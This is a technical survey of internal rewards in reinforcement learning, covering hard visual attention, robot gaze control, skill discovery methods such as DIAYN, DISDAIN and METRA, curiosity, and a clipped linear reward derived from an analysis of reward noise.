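On photographs of 200 bird species, DT-RAM reached 86.0 per cent accuracy in an average of 1.9 steps, matching the accuracy of a three-step RAM. An ordinary pretrained network already scored 84.5 per cent, so attention added little. The first "glimpse" also covered most of the photograph.

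Because the model may stop after any glimpse, Li, Yang and colleagues trained its classifier after every glimpse instead of only the last. In a smaller RAM model without this extra training, accuracy on the birds fell from 79.9 per cent with one step to 74.7 per cent with six. With it, accuracy rose to 81.8 per cent. A better-trained classifier gives a better reward, but the extra training also improves the shared core network, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

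### Cluttered digits and hidden cubes

Li and colleagues made the digit task harder for their own experiments. They generated 60,000 images in the same cluttered 60 × 60 format, with one full digit and four 8 × 8 fragments, but removed the coarse surroundings from the glimpse, leaving a single 4 × 4 patch. They did this because the coarsest layer of the original retina covers almost the whole image and lets the model recognise digits without a good attention policy. Even 18 non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches would cover only 8 per cent of the image, so the policy has to find the digit and follow its strokes.

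In their robot task, the agent looks at a table of objects instead of an image. The task builds on *Robotic Occlusion Reasoning for Efficient Object Existence Prediction* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021), in which a robot moves around a table to find out whether a named object is on it. That robot was about as accurate as one that explored exhaustively, but moved only about 10 per cent as much.

In the 2023 version, a simulated humanoid has to count objects of a given kind, such as small blue cubes. The cubes come in three sizes and two colours. Each scene has at least one large cube and up to six others, and in 80 per cent of scenes a bigger cube hides one of the targets. The robot starts in front of the table and sees only through its own camera. At each step it can circle the table by 30 degrees to the left or right, or stop. It can make at most six moves, which is enough to reach the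 opposite side. When it stops, a classifier chooses a count from 0 to 6. As in RAM, the classifier and the policy share one recurrent network, but the training algorithm is PPO.

In the sample scenes that Li and colleagues show, an agent trained with the accuracy reward guesses without moving, and one trained with the logarithmic reward stops and guesses before it has seen enough. Under their own reward formula, the robot walks a reasonable distance. Li and colleagues use the scenes to illustrate the benefit of their formula and do not report how often the other two agents fail in these ways.

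Stopping early can be a sensible response to a poor reward model. If the classifier is right half the time from the front view and has not yet learned to use the side views, walking further brings no extra reward, and discounting makes it slightly worse than stopping at once. The robot and its classifier are then stuck in the same way as the untrained pair in the glimpse example.

The way the scenes are built also helps an agent that guesses, because some answers are more likely than others. The program draws the number of other cubes from a Poisson distribution with mean 4, capped at six, and then draws the number of targets uniformly between zero and that number. By this procedure alone, the right answer is zero in about a quarter of scenes and six in only about 3 per cent. An agent that always answers "zero" therefore does much better than the one in seven it would get if all seven answers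 were equally likely.

### Curricula, demonstrations and their price

Researchers knew about this instability well before Li and colleagues named the setting. According to their survey, some accepted slower training and a weaker final model. Others trained the parts of the system in stages, began with easy cases, imitated good behaviour, or designed extra rewards for the task. Li and colleagues object that these remedies require additional data or human ingenuity.

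DT-RAM uses a curriculum, which means training on easy cases before hard ones. Its designers started with a network pretrained on a large image collection, adjusted it to bird images, trained RAM with gradually more glimpses, and only then added the choice to stop. Without the gradual increase, a six-step RAM scored 80.0 per cent, barely above the 79.9 per cent of a single-step one. With it, the six-step RAM scored 81.8 per cent. The drawback is that training has more stages and somebody has to choose the schedule.

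Imitation avoids the weak early reward by giving the attention network good locations to copy. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) treats each glimpse as an experiment and calculates, for some of the training images, roughly where a glimpse would most reduce uncertainty about the class. The network then receives these locations as extra supervision, though calculating them takes additional computation.

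In robotics, people can show the robot where to look. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) trains a two-armed robot with a movable camera on recorded human gaze. The robot processes the region around the gaze point in more detail. It performed as well as or better than robots that processed the whole view evenly, and it used less computation. The method requires equipment that tracks the operator's eyes in sync with the robot's movements, and its gaze policy uses no learned reward.

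### AdaptiveNN: a reward for each fixation

Wang and colleagues returned to the internal reward and applied it to much larger networks. Their system, AdaptiveNN, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, first looks quickly at a shrunken copy of the whole image, then takes a sequence of detailed patches called fixations. They prove that the gradient of the expected task loss splits into a term for ordinary feature learning and a policy-gradient term whose reward is the model's own negative loss. They call this "self-rewarding reinforcement learning". It extends the two-part gradient given above to a sequence of fixations and to any task with a loss.

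In practice, the reward for each fixation is the amount by which it lowers the loss. Suppose the log loss is 1.2 after the quick look, 0.5 after one fixation and 0.45 after two. The rewards are then 0.7 and 0.05, each multiplied by a constant weight. These separate rewards show which fixation helped, whereas RAM gives a single reward at the end.

The model is "self-rewarding" in the sense that the state of its own classifier determines how much a given fixation lowers the loss. It does not grade its own answers, because the loss compares each answer with a correct label supplied from outside.

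AdaptiveNN also handles stopping differently from DT-RAM. During training, the number of fixations comes from a fixed random distribution, so the policy cannot learn to stop early and guess. A value network learns to predict how much further fixations would lower the loss. After training, the system stops when this prediction falls below a threshold, which users can raise to save computation without retraining.

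The reduction in computation depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. The table lists the number of arithmetic operations per image, in billions, at about the same accuracy.

| Task and underlying network | Accuracy | Whole image | AdaptiveNN | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in 1,000 classes, DeiT-S | 81.6% | 15.5 | 2.86 | 5.4× |
| Objects in 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 12.1 | 3.37 | 3.6× |
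| Speed-limit signs in road scenes, ResNet-50 | 90.2% | about 76 | about 2.7 | 27.9× |

Photographers usually put the object in the middle of the picture, but a road sign may fill only a tiny part of a 960 × 1,280-pixel scene. On chest X-rays, a model trained only with labels for whether pneumonia was present learned to fixate on the regions that radiologists had marked.

Wang and colleagues also compared AdaptiveNN with the older attention model RAM and its successor, DRAM, on finding all the requested digits in images containing 6 to 10 digits. AdaptiveNN succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while RAM and DRAM generally succeeded no more than about 20 per cent of the time. Like AdaptiveNN, DRAM starts from a shrunken view of the whole image (*Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, 2021), so this first view cannot account for the whole difference. AdaptiveNN differs from both models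 in several other ways, including its reward, and this comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

### A robot eye rewarded by a robot hand

For robots that handle objects, it is less obvious what the label should be, since there is no digit or count to recover. *Eye, Robot* (Kerr, Hari and colleagues, 2025) uses the movements of a human operator. Its robot, EyeRobot, has one arm and a mechanical eye that swivels. The operator's demonstrations show how to move the arm but not where to look. A "hand" policy learns to imitate them from the eye's images, and the eye gets more reward the closer the hand's predicted movement is to the operator's.

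The Fréchet distance measures how close the two paths are. It is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, both from end to end without turning back. The reward is the negative of this distance.

Training of this kind requires the views the eye would have seen if it had looked elsewhere. Kerr and colleagues recorded the demonstrations with a 360-degree camera, so that a program could render any view afterwards. They first trained the eye to find objects, using a reward computed by a fixed formula, and then trained it together with the hand. The eye learned to look for a towel, and to switch to the bucket once the arm had grasped the towel.

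This arrangement satisfies all three conditions for an internal reward: the hand policy is a learned model, it trains on views that the eye collects, and the two train together. But the hand policy predicts continuous movements instead of classes, so the formal analysis by Li and colleagues doesn't cover this arrangement.

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal reward more narrowly. It first trains a gaze policy to fixate on any named object, with the distance between the fixation point and the object as a fixed penalty. It then freezes this policy and trains a "target selector", which picks an object from a short list every 15 frames. Only the selector's reward depends on the gripper policy, which is still learning. Current work thus still uses staged training, though this version needs a list of objects for every task and separate vision models to locate them.

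The finished robot uses one fixed stereo camera and simulates eye movement by warping its images. Across the real-world tasks, standard policies succeeded 52 per cent of the time with additional cameras on the wrists and 27 per cent without them. EyeRobot 2.0, which had no wrist cameras, scored 69 per cent where the wrist view was clear, compared with 64 per cent for the wrist-camera policies. Where the grasped object blocked the wrist view, it scored 48 per cent, compared with 22 per cent. These comparisons test the whole design, not the internal reward alone. Hari and colleagues attribute much of the gain to sharper detail at the fixation point and to describing the gripper's movements relative to that point.

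Blocked views remain a problem for robots in general. *Recovering the View* (2026) studies this problem with two robot arms, one carrying a camera and the other handling objects, while people put obstacles in the way. This physical task resembles the counting task, but the robot has to act on what it finds, not just report a number.

### Certainty without a label

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, removed the label from the internal part of the reward. They fine-tune a pretrained household robot policy in simulation, on tasks such as finding a mug and picking it up. Success comes only at the end of a long episode, so they add a small reward at every step for *self-certainty*, a measure borrowed from work on language models:

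$$R_{SC} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|} \log\left(|A|\,\pi_\theta(i)\right).$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, 20 for this robot, and $\pi_\theta(i)$ is the probability of action $i$. Self-certainty is 0 if every action has a probability of 0.05, and about 1.39 if one action has a probability of 0.81 and the other 19 have 0.01 each.

The value is 1.39 whichever action has the 0.81, including one that drives the robot into a wall. Labels correct a classifier that is confidently wrong, but nothing similar corrects self-certainty. The policy supplies its own reward and can raise it by becoming more decisive. Yong and colleagues argue that a well-trained policy tends to be certain when a task is going well. The signal is therefore useful only to the extent that earlier training has already tied certainty to success.

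They therefore keep a reward for completing the task, with a weight of 10 against 0.1 for self-certainty. The gap is smaller in practice because the agent receives the self-certainty reward at every step. At 1.39 per step before weighting, the weighted reward over a hundred steps would total about 14 before discounting, more than the reward for success.

The full method also uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to estimate progress, but only during a short initial phase that prepares the value function. The table shows success rates in per cent.

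| Task | Success reward only | With self-certainty | With progress estimates | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Find an object | 85.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.1 |

Self-certainty helps on its own, most on the third task, which was not in the original training. Combined with the progress estimates, it adds only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points, and Yong and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. A score that also counts speed rose on all three tasks, so the robot was not prolonging episodes to collect more certainty reward. But giving self-certainty too much weight made the policy lose skills it had learned earlier, and its performance collapsed.

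## Discovering skills and exploring without a task

In unsupervised skill discovery, the label is a random skill number that the policy has to make recognisable through its behaviour, rather than a fact about the world such as a digit or an object count. The environment supplies no reward. Researchers hope the policy will develop useful behaviours, such as walking, turning and jumping, that make later tasks quicker to learn.

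### Variational Intrinsic Control

In 2016, Gregor and colleagues tried to find everything an agent can reliably bring about from a given starting state. They measured this by the mutual information between the skill and the state in which the episode ends, called *empowerment*. Empowerment is high when the skills end in many different states and each skill nearly always ends in its own state.

The discriminator receives only the first and last states, and the policy trains on the logarithmic reward. Training can also adjust the prior so that the program draws high-reward skills more often. In a small grid world with a random push after about one in five steps, an agent with a fixed, uniform prior learned 30 skills that headed for different parts of the grid.

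A skill here is a policy that can react to the agent's current state, which matters when the environment is unpredictable. In a 25 × 25 grid of four rooms with random pushes, policies that reacted to the agent's position could reliably reach about 46 distinguishable end states in 25 steps, compared with about 5 for sequences of moves chosen in advance.

The four-room figures come from a second algorithm, which Gregor and colleagues designed after the first one failed with neural networks. Instead of skill numbers, it uses a network that infers the agent's action at each step from the final observation. The agent's reward is higher when the final observation better reveals its actions. Even random actions lead to a final observation, so this network has useful training data from the start. Without the pushes, the agent could reach about 400 distinguishable end states in the same grid. *Variational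 Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this reward is biased when the environment responds randomly to actions, and that the bias can harm training.

### Diversity is All You Need

The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied to simulated robots. Writing $Z$ for the skill, $S$ for the state, $A$ for the action and $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy, they maximise

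$$\mathcal{H}(Z) - \mathcal{H}(Z \mid S) + \mathcal{H}(A \mid S, Z).$$

$\mathcal{H}(Z)$ is largest when every skill is equally likely, so "Diversity Is All You Need" fixes a uniform prior over skills rather than learning it. $\mathcal{H}(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the state is known, and the discriminator's reward lowers it. The $\mathcal{H}(A \mid S, Z)$ term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. This should push skills apart, because random actions will make two similar skills overlap and the discriminator will confuse them.

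At every step, the policy earns the logarithmic reward, $\log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, for the state it has reached. The $\log p(z)$ term matters here because some episodes can end early. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and the policy would do best to end the episode at once, for example by falling over. If the number of rewards were fixed, the term would make no difference on average.

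A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip, and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. Some skills did well on the standard benchmark tasks even though training never used the task reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues also compared their fixed prior with the trainable prior of Variational Intrinsic Control. On the cheetah, the trainable prior soon concentrated on a handful of skills. It sampled skills that were already distinct more often, so they received more training, while the others stopped improving.

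Eysenbach and colleagues applied the skills to tasks by training a controller that picks a skill every few steps. The cheetah learned to jump hurdles this way and the ant learned to visit five waypoints in order, and both did better than standard methods without skills. Performance on the ant task improved further when the discriminator received only the position of the ant's centre of mass. This restriction adds a little human supervision to an otherwise unsupervised method, because a person chooses which differences matter.

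### Why new places earn nothing

Suppose there are 128 equally likely skills. In a state that the discriminator has often seen under one skill, it can give that skill a probability close to 1, and the reward is close to $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits. In an unfamiliar state, it may give each skill a probability of 1/128, and the reward is 0. If it misclassifies the state and gives the true skill a probability of only 0.001, the reward is about −3 bits.

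The policy therefore loses reward by going somewhere new, even if the move is good. If only skill 5 goes through a certain door, the true posterior probability of skill 5 beyond that door is 1, and an ideal discriminator would give the full reward of 7 bits. This posterior changes if other skills start to use the door. A real discriminator gives no reward until it has seen enough episodes from the far side, and the low reward makes those episodes rarer. Gregor and colleagues described this difficulty in 2016, and Strouse and colleagues named it "pessimistic exploration".

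Strouse and colleagues attribute this problem to two kinds of uncertainty that the reward does not distinguish. *Aleatoric* uncertainty arises when several skills visit the same state. Only a change in the policy can reduce it, so a low reward is appropriate. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises when the discriminator has too little data about a state. More visits would reduce it, but the low reward discourages them.

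### DISDAIN: a bonus for disagreement

Their remedy, called DISDAIN (short for "discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward"), trains several discriminators from different random starting points. They all learn from the same data, so they should agree about familiar states, but they may differ about unfamiliar ones. With $N$ discriminators, the policy receives a bonus of

$$r_{\text{DISDAIN}} = \mathcal{H}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_{\phi_i}(z \mid \tau)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{H}\left[q_{\phi_i}(z \mid \tau)\right],$$

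which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The table works this out in bits for two discriminators and 128 skills.

| What the two discriminators output | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is certain of a different skill | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both give all 128 skills equal probability | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Both split evenly between the same two skills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
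| Both are certain of the same skill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the discriminators disagree completely, their average is an even split between two skills, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The third row is the aleatoric case, in which two skills overlap and the discriminators have learned this, so the policy rightly receives no bonus. The second row shows a weakness. If both discriminators assign every skill the same probability in a new state, the state earns no bonus, even though the policy should explore it. DISDAIN therefore relies on untrained discriminators making different arbitrary guesses.

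Strouse and colleagues tested the bonus in a grid world of four rooms with 104 states. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 20 steps, enough to reach any state but one. Skills are distinguished only by the state where the agent ends up, so at most 103 can be distinct, although the program draws from 128 numbers. Strouse and colleagues measured success by the *effective number of skills*, which is 2 raised to the power of the average reward in bits. An average of 4.9 bits corresponds to about 30 skills.

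Without a bonus, the agents never learned more than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, reaching about 90 in the best runs. The reported averages cover only the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. Training several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the bonus. A simple bonus for rarely visited end states did about as well as DISDAIN, which is unsurprising in a world with only 104 states to count.

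The second experiment used 57 Atari video games, which have too many screens to count, so Strouse and colleagues instead compared DISDAIN with random network distillation (RND). RND is a general exploration bonus that rewards the agent where a trained network cannot yet reproduce the output of a fixed, random one. The experiment used 64 skill numbers, and the table shows in how many games each bonus improved on skill discovery without a bonus.

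| Addition | Games with more skills | Gain above 5 skills | Gain above 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Several discriminators, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| RND | 28 | 2 | 1 |

RND improved results in about half the games, no better than chance, and giving it more weight made results worse. Strouse and colleagues think RND did poorly because it was designed for fixed task rewards. RND also measures whether the screen is new, while DISDAIN measures whether the discriminators can still learn more about which skill led there.

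*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the bonus is "consumable". If one skill reaches the far room first, the discriminators train on its visits until they agree, and later skills earn no bonus for going there. The original experiments show that this need not cause failure in four small rooms, but it is a larger problem where a distant region has space for many skills. Li and colleagues later reached nearly the same result in the four rooms with a single discriminator by replacing the logarithm in the reward formula.

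### Distinguishable but hardly different

A more basic objection is that a policy can earn the maximum reward without doing anything interesting. A robot could stand still and hold one joint at a slightly different angle for each of its 128 skills. If the discriminator can tell these angles apart, the reward is 7 bits, and running to 128 different places would earn no more. Mutual information measures how well the states identify the skill, so shrinking the distances between them from metres to millimetres does not change it.

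In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues encouraged random actions in DIAYN so that the agent would explore more widely. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, found that DIAYN and related methods still explored little of several simulated environments, and they proposed a reward that depends on distance.

METRA trains an encoder $\phi$ that maps each state to a point in a small abstract space, often with only two dimensions. A skill $z$ is a direction in that space, and the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the movement in that direction:

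$$r(s, z, s') = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z.$$

Suppose one step moves the encoded point by (0.8, 0.6). The agent earns 0.8 if the skill is the direction (1, 0), 0.6 if it is (0, 1), and −0.8 if it is (−1, 0). Over an episode, the rewards add up to the net movement along $z$, so the agent earns nothing overall by stepping back and forth.

The encoder could inflate these rewards by spreading its points further apart. A constraint is meant to prevent this by keeping the encoded points of any two states one step apart within a distance of 1. If a robot can change a joint angle in three steps, moving between the two postures can earn at most 3, while reaching a place 200 steps away can earn up to 200. The reward therefore favours long journeys over small twitches. The encoder still learns from the policy's own data while the policy trains, so the reward is internal, even though no classifier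 estimates a probability.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving when a four-legged robot and a humanoid had just camera images as input. A controller using METRA's skills also got the best or nearly the best results on five later tasks. For most of the robots, however, the main measure was how much ground the skills covered, which is close to what METRA is rewarded for.

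METRA can fail to reward repetitive movement. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that if a robot senses only its own body, its observations are the same at the start and end of a walking cycle. The net movement in the encoder's space is then zero, and so is the total reward. Adding the robot's position in the world avoids this, but position can grow without limit while joint angles can't, so METRA can collect its reward by changing position and neglect the rest of the robot's behaviour.

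### Whether mutual information was at fault

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation for METRA's success. ("MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning.) They show that in practice METRA enforces its constraint only on average. In a trained system the average squared length of a step in the encoder's space was 0.99, close to the limit of 1, but many individual steps exceeded the limit. With the constraint in this weaker form, the encoder's objective is approximately a lower bound on mutual information:

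$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z'}\right].$$

The part before the minus sign is METRA's reward, which is high when a step matches the skill in use. The part after it grows with the length of the step, and also when the step would match other skills, drawn at random as $z'$. When Zheng and colleagues trained METRA's encoder directly on this bound, the ant covered as much ground as before.

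They then built a simpler method on the same bound, contrastive successor features (CSF), and tested it on six tasks with ten runs each. It covered as much as the best earlier methods on four of them. It did much better than METRA with a robot arm called Robobin and worse with the four-legged robot. When the skills had to reach chosen goals, CSF did better than METRA on the ant but slightly worse on the four-legged robot, the humanoid and a kitchen task.

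These results support using mutual information to train the encoder, but not as a sufficient reward for the policy. CSF's policy, like METRA's, receives only the part of the bound before the minus sign. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the whole bound, it failed to discover skills. They call the omitted part an "anti-exploration term", which fits because it penalises long steps. CSF also failed badly when they replaced the product of step and skill with other formulas that still gave valid bounds on mutual information. So a good part of CSF's success comes from rewarding movement in a direction, as the distance-based account predicts.

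### Guidance from outside

Researchers largely accept the objection in work from 2026. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats that mutual information can lead to static behaviour. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) examines what else gives structure to the behaviour in five methods built on mutual information. One requires the policy to imitate natural human motion, and another uses a task reward to push the robot to leap, climb and cross obstacles. In the paper's own method, agents develop useful movements by playing competitive games against each other, and mutual information sorts these movements into a small set of skills that a person can select directly.

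Choosing what the discriminator observes can also guide skill discovery. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the logarithmic reward but trains several discriminators, each on a different part of the robot's observations. To earn the full reward, a skill must be recognisable from each part, so one distinctive joint angle is no longer enough. The method resembles DIAYN's restriction of the discriminator to the ant's centre of mass, but it divides the observations instead of discarding most of them.

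METRA and CSF learn their skills first and then train a controller to choose among them. Wayfarer, the agent presented in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), learns skills and how to choose among them at the same time. Its choices in the game determine the experience from which it learns new skills, which then become available to choose. The game's score therefore indirectly affects which skills develop.

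Researchers have also applied skill discovery to language models. *UpSkill* (2026) trains a model to give recognisably different answers for different values of a hidden variable, and also rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. The method aims to raise the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, since attempts that all follow the same reasoning add little to that chance. The old objection to skill discovery still applies, because answers can differ in wording but not in approach. The reward for correctness does at least discourage differences that make an answer wrong.

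### Curiosity and the noisy TV

The other large family of methods for exploring without a task is curiosity, which rewards the agent for a predictor's errors. The best-known version is in Pathak and colleagues' *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017).

Some things stay unpredictable however long the network trains. If a screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random at each step, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. The error for a door that always opens onto the same room may start larger, but it falls close to 0 after enough visits. A curious agent will then prefer the screen, a failure that researchers call the "noisy TV" problem.

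Pathak and colleagues reduced the problem by predicting a summary of the observation instead of the pixels. They trained the summary to contain whatever helps to infer the agent's action from two successive observations. Leaves moving in the wind don't help, so the summary can omit them. This protection fails if the agent holds the television's remote control. Pressing the button changes the picture, so training favors including the picture in the summary, but the agent still can't predict the next channel.

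Rewards based on a discriminator don't draw the agent to noise in this way, because the discriminator can't infer the skill from a random picture. Gregor and colleagues tested this by adding two randomly moving distractors to their four-room grid, and the agent's empowerment did not change. In another test, the agent could change which two digits were displayed, but the environment chose the handwriting at random. There were 100 pairs of digits and more than three billion possible images. With ten actions, the agent reached the equivalent of 99.5 distinct states, almost all of the 100 it could control.

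A curious agent moves on from familiar places because its reward falls as the reward model learns. An agent that is learning skills tends to stay in them, since its reward comes from a discriminator and rises as the discriminator learns. When the reward model learns slowly, a curious agent therefore stays in one place for longer, while an agent that is learning skills leaves a promising place too soon.

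A falling reward also makes it hard for the agent to keep what it has found, because it has no reason to return to a place it can predict. For this reason, when Park and colleagues evaluated exploration methods, including curiosity and RND, they counted every place visited at any time in training. The methods still failed to explore fully with the simulated ant, whose joints and position can combine in endless ways. They mostly produced chaotic movement, because a new combination of leg angles produces prediction error as well as a new place does.

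DISDAIN combines a reward for skills that the discriminators can recognise, which rises during training, with a bonus for disagreement among the discriminators, which falls. In the Atari experiments of Strouse and colleagues, the bonus tended to dominate early in training and fade as the skills stabilised. The agent therefore had a reason to visit new states before the discriminators could recognise its skills there, and a reason to keep those skills afterwards.

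## Noise in the reward and the clipped linear reward

DISDAIN gives the policy extra reward where its discriminators are still unreliable. Li and colleagues used a simpler method, changing the formula that turns the discriminator's probability into a reward. A discriminator that is still learning makes errors whatever the formula, but some formulas magnify them more than others. The logarithm greatly magnifies errors in small probabilities.

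*Reward noise* is the difference between the reward the policy receives and the reward it would receive under the oracle posterior, the true $p(y \mid \tau)$.

### What an unfinished discriminator costs

To estimate how much the noise matters, Li and colleagues trained RAM, the digit-reading attention model, in two ways. In one, the policy and the discriminator learned together as usual. In the other, a discriminator taken from an already trained model supplied the rewards, as a stand-in for the oracle. They ran both versions with the accuracy reward and with the logarithmic reward. Training went better with the already trained discriminator, and they attributed the gap between the training curves to noise.

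They call this test "reward hacking", which is confusing because the term normally describes a policy that scores high without doing what its designers wanted, and nothing like that happens here.

The gap may reflect more than noise, because a finished discriminator is more accurate than an untrained one and also stays the same while the policy learns. Gregor and colleagues got their skill-discovery algorithm to work by freezing the reward for a while, even though the frozen discriminator was only partly trained, so some of the benefit may come from stability alone. The finished discriminator is also an imperfect stand-in for an oracle, because it learned from the glimpses of a competent policy, and an untrained policy produces different ones.

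### From errors in probability to errors in reward

The derivation covers a whole family of formulas at once. Let $g$ be any increasing function, and define the generalised reward as

$$r_g = g\big(q_\phi(y \mid \tau)\big) - g\big(p(y)\big).$$

The reward is logarithmic when $g(x) = \ln x$ and linear when $g(x) = x$. The *linear reward*, $q_\phi(y \mid \tau) - p(y)$, is the discriminator's probability for the true label minus the prior.

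Now write $p$ for the oracle posterior and $q = p + \varepsilon$ for the discriminator's output, so that $\varepsilon$ is the discriminator's error. The prior term cancels, and the reward noise is $g(p+\varepsilon) - g(p)$. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

$$g(p+\varepsilon) - g(p) \approx g'(p)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(p)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

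Suppose the errors are symmetric around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The first term then averages zero, and the second averages $\tfrac{1}{2} g''(p)\sigma^2$, which is the bias of the reward. The reward's variance is about $g'(p)^2\sigma^2$, since the symmetry removes a term in $\varepsilon^3$.

| Reward formula | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $-\sigma^2 / (2p^2)$ | $\sigma^2 / p^2$ |
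| Linear | 0 | $\sigma^2$ |

These values are exact for the linear reward, because its noise equals $\varepsilon$. For the logarithmic reward, both values grow without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

In the skill-discovery task with 128 equally likely skills, the prior is about 0.008. Suppose the oracle posterior for the true skill is 0.02 and the discriminator is equally likely to output 0.03 or 0.01. The table compares this case with the same errors at a posterior of 0.5.

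| Oracle posterior | Error in the logarithmic reward | Average | Error in the linear reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.41 or −0.69 | −0.14 | +0.01 or −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.0198 or −0.0202 | −0.0002 | +0.01 or −0.01 | 0 |

The approximate formula puts the bias at −0.125 in the first row, close to the exact −0.14.

The smaller numbers in the linear columns prove little by themselves, because multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect on REINFORCE as taking steps 100 times larger. At any given posterior $p$, the slope $g'(p)$ also scales the useful signal as much as the noise. If the posterior rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the logarithmic reward rises by 0.41, whether the cause is a better action or a discriminator error.

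The logarithmic and linear rewards behave differently when a batch of episodes mixes small posteriors with large ones. A mistaken rise in the posterior from 0.02 to 0.03 increases the logarithmic reward as much as a real improvement from 0.5 to 0.75, because both multiply the probability by 1.5. The linear reward increases by 0.01 for the mistake and 0.25 for the improvement. A few episodes with tiny posteriors can therefore dominate a policy update under the logarithmic reward, but not under the linear one.

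The downward bias of the logarithmic reward is a familiar quantity in another form. Averaging it over the labels, each weighted by its true probability $p_y$, gives

$$-\sum_y p_y \frac{\sigma_y^2}{2p_y^2} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \frac{\sigma_y^2}{p_y}.$$

To second order, this is minus the average Kullback–Leibler gap between the reward and the mutual information, so the lower bound and the bias describe the same shortfall.

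The expansion also predicts that a function that bends downwards, such as the square root, gives rewards that are too low on average, and that one that bends upwards, such as the square, gives rewards that are too high. Only a straight line avoids both errors everywhere, because it has no curvature. Li and colleagues also compared several other choices of $g$ in experiments and kept the linear one.

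### Clipping at the prior

The formula they finally propose also replaces negative rewards with zero:

$$r = \max\big(q_\phi(y \mid \tau) - p(y),\ 0\big).$$

Their reason is that the true label's probability should be at least as high after an observation as before it. If the discriminator gives the label a probability below its prior, they treat the shortfall as noise.

That holds on average, but not in every episode. In the glimpse example, where the left edge usually reveals whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, one glimpse in ten is misleading. After a misleading glimpse, a perfect discriminator gives the true digit a probability of 0.1, below its prior of 0.5. The linear reward of −0.4 is correct in that case, but clipping sets it to 0, which raises the average reward for looking at the edge from 0.32 to 0.36.

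Strouse and colleagues had already clipped negative logarithmic rewards in their DISDAIN experiments. They first argued that this gave a tighter lower bound on mutual information, since a negative reward means the discriminator is doing worse than chance. They later withdrew the argument because it applies to clipping the average reward at zero, and they had clipped each reward separately. They now describe clipping as a heuristic that generally helped. In the glimpse example, clipping each logarithmic reward raises the average to 0.53 nats, which is above the mutual information of 0.37 nats, so the average is no longer a lower bound.

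Clipping can change the logarithmic reward much more than the linear reward. With 128 skills, the linear reward ranges from −1/128, or about −0.008, to 0.992. The logarithmic reward has a maximum of 4.85 nats but no lower limit, and a probability of 0.001 gives about −2.1 nats.

The next experiments mostly compare the clipped linear reward with a clipped logarithmic one. Clipping makes this comparison fairer than the derivation alone suggests, because it removes the region below the prior, where the logarithm is steepest. With ten digits and a prior of 0.1, outputs of 0.01 and 0.03 both earn zero under either formula. The logarithm still magnifies errors just above the prior, where its slope is 10 for ten digits and 128 for 128 skills. Its slope falls to 1, matching the linear reward's, as the output approaches 1.

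### Digits, cubes and four rooms

Li and colleagues tested the clipped linear reward on cluttered digits with RAM and with DT-RAM, the version that chooses when to stop. They also tested it on the humanoid robot that counts partly hidden cubes and on skill discovery in the four-room grid. They compared it with the clipped logarithmic reward and the accuracy reward, and in the four-room grid also with DISDAIN. They found that the clipped linear reward made training faster and more stable, and gave better final performance on the digit and counting tasks.

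In the four-rooms environment, the clipped linear reward with a single discriminator came close to DISDAIN. It greatly improved on the clipped logarithmic reward, which never exceeded 30 skills without a bonus in the experiments of Strouse and colleagues. In an ablation, clipping the linear reward added about 23 skills.

These results can improve by less than the 103 reachable end states suggest. The program draws from 128 equally likely skill numbers, so some skills must share an end state. In the best arrangement, 78 skills have a state each and the other 50 form 25 pairs, with each pair sharing a state. The effective number of skills is then about 98. The best DISDAIN runs, at about 90, were already near this maximum.

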